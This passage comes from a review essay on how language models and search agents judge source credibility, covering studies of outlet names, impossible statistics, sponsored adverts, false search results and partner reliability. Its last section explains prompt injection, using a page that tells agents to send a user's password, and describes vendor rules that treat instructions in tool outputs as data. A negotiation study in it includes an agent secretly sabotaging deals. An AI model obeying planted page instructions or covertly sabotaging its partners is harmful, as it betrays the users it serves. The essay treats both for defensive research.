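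Khan and colleagues found that names in text have a similar influence. When models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events, swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they picked. In another test, the models sensibly took the subject into account, choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

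Results differ on whether instructions can remove this influence. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, which had little effect. Liao and Cao told models to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, and the outlet's advantage fell by 89%. Instructions may work better when they give the model another basis for its judgment. Song and colleagues found that telling models a web address had nothing to do with price had almost no effect, but telling them that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. The studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

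### Expert style and impossible numbers

A report can also seem credible because it describes its methods and gives precise statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check such statistics. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then made their own estimates. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, supported his or her estimate.

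In one version, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed with a company, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require a sample of about eight million customers.

When nobody agreed with the analyst, adding impossible statistics to a sound method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had almost no effect, so the analyst's influence depended somewhat on the method but much less on whether the numbers were possible.

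Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect impossible statistics in isolation but don't use this ability when combining sources. The evidence varies by topic, as the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence; an equal share would be 25%.

| Topic | Spotted the flaw in isolation | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
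|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Advertising returns | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Disease prevalence | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

The results for disease prevalence support their conclusion, because the model nearly always spotted the flaw in isolation but still gave the statistics full weight in the conversation. With advertising, it rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation, so it had little ability to apply in the conversation. With customer retention, it gave the impossible statistics no extra weight, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved similarly. Treating the analyst as equal to one who gives no statistics is still too generous, because an impossible number suggests carelessness or fraud and should make the analyst less credible.

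The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. The next table shows the analyst's influence before and after the checklist, on a scale from 0 (the model followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed the analyst).

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 to 0.28 | 0.68 to 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 to 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.42 |
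| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 to 0.38 | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 to 0.26 | 0.58 to 0.54 |

Such prompts widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call the effect "blanket skepticism" because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, but that description is too harsh. However, the checklist is a best case, since the people who wrote it knew in advance what was wrong.

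One proposed explanation is that models don't learn to check a report's statistics because published statistics are almost always consistent. During training, expert style is a good sign of quality, and checking the numbers adds little. The style may become less reliable once anyone can produce it with a language model. Suppose 80% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones are written like expert analysis. The style then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and raises the probability that a report is sound from 50% to 89%. If 80% of unsound reports also have the style, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. A model that learned from the older reports would still believe unsound ones written in that style.

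Checking the numbers would help for a while, but forgers can run the same checks before they publish. An outlet's name should remain a useful cue for longer, if the page comes from that outlet. A logo in a screenshot doesn't prove that, so a system that relies on the name should confirm where the page came from before the model reads it.

### Sensitivity to motives

Even a genuine page can come from someone who is trying to sell something. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models a test like the one Oktar and colleagues had given people. The test used recommendations from strangers, neighbours, friends and partners who stood to gain different amounts. They compared each language model's ratings with those of the rational model of motives, which used the language model's own estimates of how kind each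 speaker was and how much each incentive mattered.

Four large models came close to it, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Correlations were lower for three smaller models (0.29 to 0.61) and for three models trained to reason at length (0.33 to 0.72). DeepSeek-R1, one of the models trained to reason at length, had a correlation of 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

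Wu and colleagues then gave three of the large models transcripts of 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube, with brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models also did better with short transcripts than long ones, which suggests that the extra details in the long ones made the task harder.

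The test itself may explain some of the fall. Every YouTube channel was being paid, so their motives probably varied less than those of a partner with no bonus and a stranger with a large one, which usually lowers the correlation. The adverts also described the products, which a sensible listener would take into account, but the rational model considers only motives. The experiment is therefore better evidence that language models need reminding about motives than that they can't reason about them. All ten language models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

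### Arguments from unexpected authors

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) asks what happens when an argument doesn't fit its supposed author. A follow-up study asked six AI systems to rate the strength of arguments from 0 to 1, attributing each argument to different authors, and collected 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.74 for CODEPINK and 0.72 for College Republicans. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores, so the low national-security score seems to come from the mismatch between the argument and the group.

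The effect was small for GPT-4o on every pair of authors tested, and Loi notes that the experiments didn't separate a poor fit from other differences between authors, such as expertise. In earlier exploratory tests, an unexpected author sometimes raised an argument's score. Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score for an argument to relax Germany's limit on public borrowing from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets. Its written explanation was that the economic pressures must be severe if even Lindner had changed his mind.

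For the same reason, a shopper might give more weight to a shop assistant who recommends a brand he doesn't usually favour. But a surprising attribution may also be false. Suppose 1% of attributions to a group are false and a fifth of the false ones contain a certain argument, while the group would make that argument in only one of every thousand statements. If someone attributes the argument to the group, the attribution is about twice as likely to be false as true. This is a good reason to doubt that the group made the argument, but it doesn't make the argument weaker.

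Loi therefore wants models to judge three things separately: the argument, the credibility of its author and whether the attribution is genuine. This is part of a proposed "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit rules that people could inspect and challenge. Models would still take sources into account. Ignoring the source works for a mathematical proof, which a reader can check, but it discards useful information when a reader has to take someone's word. Under the rules, models would state their reasons, show where their claims come from and give extra credit to statements that require a real sacrifice from the speaker.

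The last rule would be hard to apply, because a model seldom knows what a speaker lost by making a statement, and speakers who know the rule have a reason to fake concessions. Loi recognizes both problems and would give credit only where the loss is real and relevant. Separating the three judgements is easier to enforce, because anyone can change the name on an argument and check whether the model's score for its logic changes.

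## How AI agents handle sources of mixed reliability

In most experiments on credibility cues, researchers choose the documents a language model sees. A search agent is a language model that decides for itself what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. Other agents work with the same partners repeatedly and can learn from their past performance. Both kinds of agent have more chances to catch a mistake than a model that answers one question from two documents.

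### One false article at the top of the results

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. A language model invented the laws, companies and events, so that agents would have to search for the answers. The researchers gave 43% of the sites low credibility. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions, ten times each, with up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. The researchers warned the models that some sources were unreliable and told them to compare several.

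The researchers ran every question twice, once with normal search results and once with a single false article at the top. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and called the correct figure a common error.

| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with the false article on top |
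|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models got almost nothing right in either condition.

An agent that compared its sources should have easily identified the false article. At least four others contradicted it, and independent mistakes seldom produce exactly the same figure.

The agents hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page views with it, compared with 6.45 without it. The agents also remained confident even as their accuracy fell sharply. In a typical run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered "$8.7 million" with 90% confidence, for a Brier score of 0.81. Reading more didn't always help, since GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

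Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents treat a high rank as a sign of quality. That is plausible, but they never tested the false article at a lower rank, so its confident rebuttal of the correct figure may explain much of the result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

People using the same search tool got 98% of a sample of 50 questions right with normal results and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. The comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because the same participants seem to have answered each question in both conditions, and some would have remembered the right answer from the first time.

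### Looks, relevance and truth

A search result can look untrustworthy, fail to address the question or be false. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested these faults separately by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for each search. In one condition, every document looked trustworthy, addressed the question and was accurate. In each of the other six, just one of these qualities was missing, from either half or all of the documents. Twelve systems answered 400 questions under each condition.

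Several small open-weight agents ignored where documents appeared to come from. Search-R1, for example, got 78% to 80% of its answers right whether the pages seemed to be from respectable sites or from notorious fake-news domains. OpenAI's models became more cautious when every page looked disreputable. GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14%. On its highest setting, it used up all its searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32%.

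The disreputable-looking pages in this test were accurate, so Search-R1's habit of ignoring appearances was the best policy there, although no agent could have known the pages were accurate. On the real web, where a fake-news domain is a good sign of falsehood, the same habit would lead an agent to accept false claims.

False documents were harder for a small agent called SpiqaDR to handle than irrelevant ones. When every document was irrelevant, it admitted 38% of the time that it couldn't answer, but when every document was relevant but false, it did so only 15% of the time. This makes sense, because an agent can recognize an irrelevant page by comparing it with the question, but needs other evidence to recognize a false one.

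Some agents could answer from memory when every document was false. In that case, GPT-5-mini on its middle setting answered 60% of the questions about Wikipedia topics correctly. On a harder set of questions, which models can seldom answer without searching, almost every system's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

When half the documents were false, an agent could find the truth by searching repeatedly, because the accurate documents all drew on the same evidence while the false ones differed from one another. If three pages date a bridge to 1912 and three others give 1897, 1905 and 1931, then 1912 is the obvious choice. This wouldn't work if a group of sites had agreed on a false date.

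Rousseau and colleagues also proposed a score that gives credit for not answering when the evidence is bad. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Declining to answer, or running out of searches, earns 1 minus the share of good documents. The table averages the three tests in which one quality was entirely missing. The last column follows from the score and includes runs in which the agent didn't present an answer properly.

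| Agent | Correct | No answer | Wrong or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 35% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini (highest setting) | 27% | 69% | 4% |

With bad sources, Search-R1 was right more often, but GPT-5-mini was the better agent if the harm from a wrong answer was more than about a seventh of the benefit from a right one. With good sources, Search-R1 got 80% right and GPT-5-mini got 63%, partly because GPT-5-mini often kept searching until it hit the limit. Caution that helps with bad sources therefore leads to fewer right answers when the sources are good.

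### A vetted library or the open web

Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the sources themselves. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared vetted sources with web search at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, while Iceland was preparing for a referendum on resuming membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged any source they thought unfit.

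Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 answers drawn from the web (35%) and in 16 of 262 answers drawn from the vetted articles (6%). These rates aren't directly comparable because the reviewers applied different tests. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but a vetted article only as outdated, so they would have missed biased vetted articles and outdated web pages. They could also see which kind of source they were judging.

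Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, so although reviewers flagged only about 10% of those citations, many answers included at least one flagged source. The reviewers mostly objected to partisan sites and opinion pieces. These are poor sources for a public information service, but their facts may still be correct.

Answers from the vetted archive addressed the question only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for answers from the web. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so it had nothing on recent events. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a disclaimer to that effect. When the archive did cover a question, reviewers found the answers about as accurate as those from the web and more often fit to publish, though the two methods had answered different questions.

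A service could get some of both benefits by searching the archive first and the web only when the archive lacks an adequate answer. At these rates, it would send about half its questions to the web. It would need to check the date of each archived article, because an outdated answer can look complete.

A less strict approach is to tell the model which sites to prefer. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted sites to web-search instructions, those sites' share of citations rose only from 12% to 21%. If a developer needs an agent to use certain sources, restricting the search to them is safer than telling the model to prefer them.

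Reviewing only the finished answer wouldn't catch every bad source. Web answers with flagged sources addressed the question about as often as the others and read about as well. Reviewers rated 47% of them fit to publish, compared with 81% of the others, but they had just inspected the sources, which most readers never do.

### Learning which partner is reliable

An agent that works repeatedly with the same partners can judge them by their history. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed language models how four other AI agents had answered five earlier questions, then asked which agent was the most reliable. In the main test of this ability, one agent was always right and the other three were always wrong.

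On a general knowledge exam, five models picked the right agent 82% to 100% of the time. On a much harder science exam, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, three large models did so 85% to 92.5% of the time, and two small ones 40% to 52.5%.

The history didn't include the correct answers, so the models had to judge their partners' answers using their own knowledge, which is expectation-based updating. This gave an advantage to models that knew more. The task was fairly easy, because a model that was sure of even one earlier answer could identify the reliable agent. Real partners are rarely always right or always wrong, and it would take more than five questions to distinguish a partner that is 80% reliable from one that is 60% reliable.

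Models that can judge their partners' history don't necessarily use it. Zhou and colleagues trained small models to answer new questions after seeing both that history and the partners' current answers. They then swapped the partners' roles, so that the partner with the good record now gave wrong answers. In one test on math problems, accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. If the model had relied on the record, accuracy should have fallen much further.

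The remedy was to split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes an assessment of each partner. It then sees the new question, the partners' answers, and its own assessment, but not the history. This stops it from skipping the history and simply picking whichever answer sounds best. On the general knowledge exam, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 84.4% without any history to 96.7%.

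The same model's accuracy dropped to 46.7% when the partner with the good record started giving wrong answers. The model gained about 12 points when the record was a good guide and lost about 38 when it wasn't. Relying on the record would therefore improve accuracy overall only if reversals happened less than about a quarter of the time. GPT-5-mini followed its partners' records less closely. It gained almost nothing from them but still got 81.1% right after the reversal.

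### From an estimate to a decision

An agent that has accurately estimated a partner's reliability must still decide whether to check the partner's work, help with it or do the job alone. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios with three decisions each. They stated the partners' chances of success and the price of every action, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. The share of scenarios in which a model got all three decisions right ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

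The models usually noticed evidence about their partners but often adjusted to it by the wrong amount. In one scenario, an agent should keep a partner on a standard contract after a success and switch to payment by results after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly became more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases, choosing payment by results after a success and an even more protective contract after a failure.

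The models also bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to test neither partner, but Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later losses by only 0.046. A test is worth buying only if some possible result would change what the agent does next, but for more than half of the needless tests across all seven models, no result could have led to a better decision.

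Yet some of the same models missed cheaper ways to learn. In a route-planning scenario, an agent could follow one adviser or reserve the routes that two advisers recommended. Reserving both cost 0.023 less at first, but would show only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, and saved 0.6 over the scenario's three decisions. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving every time, Sonnet 5 took it 14 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. When similar scenarios offered the information as a paid audit, Sonnet 5 bought it every time. It seems to have accounted for the value of information mainly when the information was labelled as a test.

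In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule implied, but this didn't eliminate mistakes. Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. Most mistakes did little harm, and even the worst model lost on average only 8% of the difference in value between the best and worst available actions. The models had no tools, and an agent that could run a short program might have calculated many of the answers.

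*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in negotiations. Five AI agents played 20 games in which they had to agree on the terms of a project, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and only these scores carried over to the next game. Trust here meant confidence that a partner would cooperate, which isn't quite the same as confidence in its reports.

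In the main version of the experiment, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Of the three scoring methods tested, the most consistent across models was a version of Beta counting, in which the model reported good and bad behaviour and a formula calculated the score.

But the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. The table shows the results for Grok-4.1-Fast in a second version of the experiment, where instructions helped most. Ranges cover the three scoring methods.

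| What the honest agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 35.5% to 45% |
| Scores and instructions for using them | 58% to 68.5% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Instructions, with scores from agents that had no instructions | 61.5% to 66% |

The uninstructed agents had formed useful scores. In the last row, other copies of the same model reached far more deals with those scores once they were told what to do with them. Instructions with fixed or random scores gave no statistically significant improvement over having no scores, so the agents needed both instructions and useful scores. The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash was at least as good at spotting the saboteur in most conditions but gained less, and its gain in the main version was not statistically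 significant.

The voting rule helps explain why knowing whom to trust wasn't enough. The saboteur would probably reject any deal, so a deal needed the votes of all four honest agents to pass. Some honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and they often held out for better terms from a partner they trusted. In about 90% of the failed games with Gemini agents in the main version, an honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest agent could have accepted. These agents usually knew who the saboteur was, but rarely realized that this made their own vote decisive.

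Developers may therefore be able to improve many agents just by having them work out, before acting, how bad each possible mistake would be and how each check could change their decision, even if the agents get no better at judging sources.

### Believing a page and obeying it

A web page can also contain instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent when a museum opens, and the museum's page gives the hours but also tells AI agents to send the user's password to an address. The agent can believe the opening hours and ignore the instruction. An agent should judge a source's claims by how reliable the source is, and follow its instructions only if it has authority over the agent. A user can choose the language of an answer, for example, but can't make a false date true. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in text an AI system will read.

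OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each policy and instruction a level of authority. In an early 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then default guidelines, and models ignore untrusted data by default. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), since replaced by a newer one, web pages, attached files and the output of software tools have no authority of their own. A model should treat any instructions in these sources as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

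*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets a similar rule for Anthropic's Claude models. It lists the parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are outside this group. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on the user's wishes.

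The two companies therefore largely agree on which instructions a model should obey. The chain of command ranks instructions, so it can't determine how much of a page's content a model should believe. The constitution addresses belief more directly. Under it, Claude should use judgement about what it reads, and may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

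A rule against following instructions from web pages makes sense when anyone can publish a page and a single mistake can be ruinous. Such instructions can be too dangerous to follow even if nearly all of them are harmless, and attackers would plant more malicious ones if agents obeyed them. Agents lose little by following this rule, because a user who wants an agent to follow an installation guide can tell it to.

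The same flat rule would work poorly for deciding what to believe, since most pages are honest. Anthropic's advice to use judgement fits this mixed environment better. Its example of the programming tool suits a source with a long, stable record and no motive to deceive. The constitution recommends treating other AI agents as colleagues, with reasonable good faith, some guardedness, and attention to how they behave. This suits repeated contact, where an agent has a record to learn from.

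Rules about which instructions an agent should obey are also easier to train and test than rules about which claims it should believe. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* reports that training models on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions made them better at resisting malicious instructions in tool outputs. A developer can check whether a model obeyed a web page that told it to send a password, but judging how far the model should have believed the page's claims requires knowing how reliable the page was.

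Neither company's rule about which instructions to obey would have protected agents from the false article about the $8.7 million fine, because the article contained no instructions. Anthropic's advice to distrust low-quality websites might have helped, since the article came from one. But the agents in that experiment had already been told to be sceptical and compare sources, and most of their answers were still wrong.
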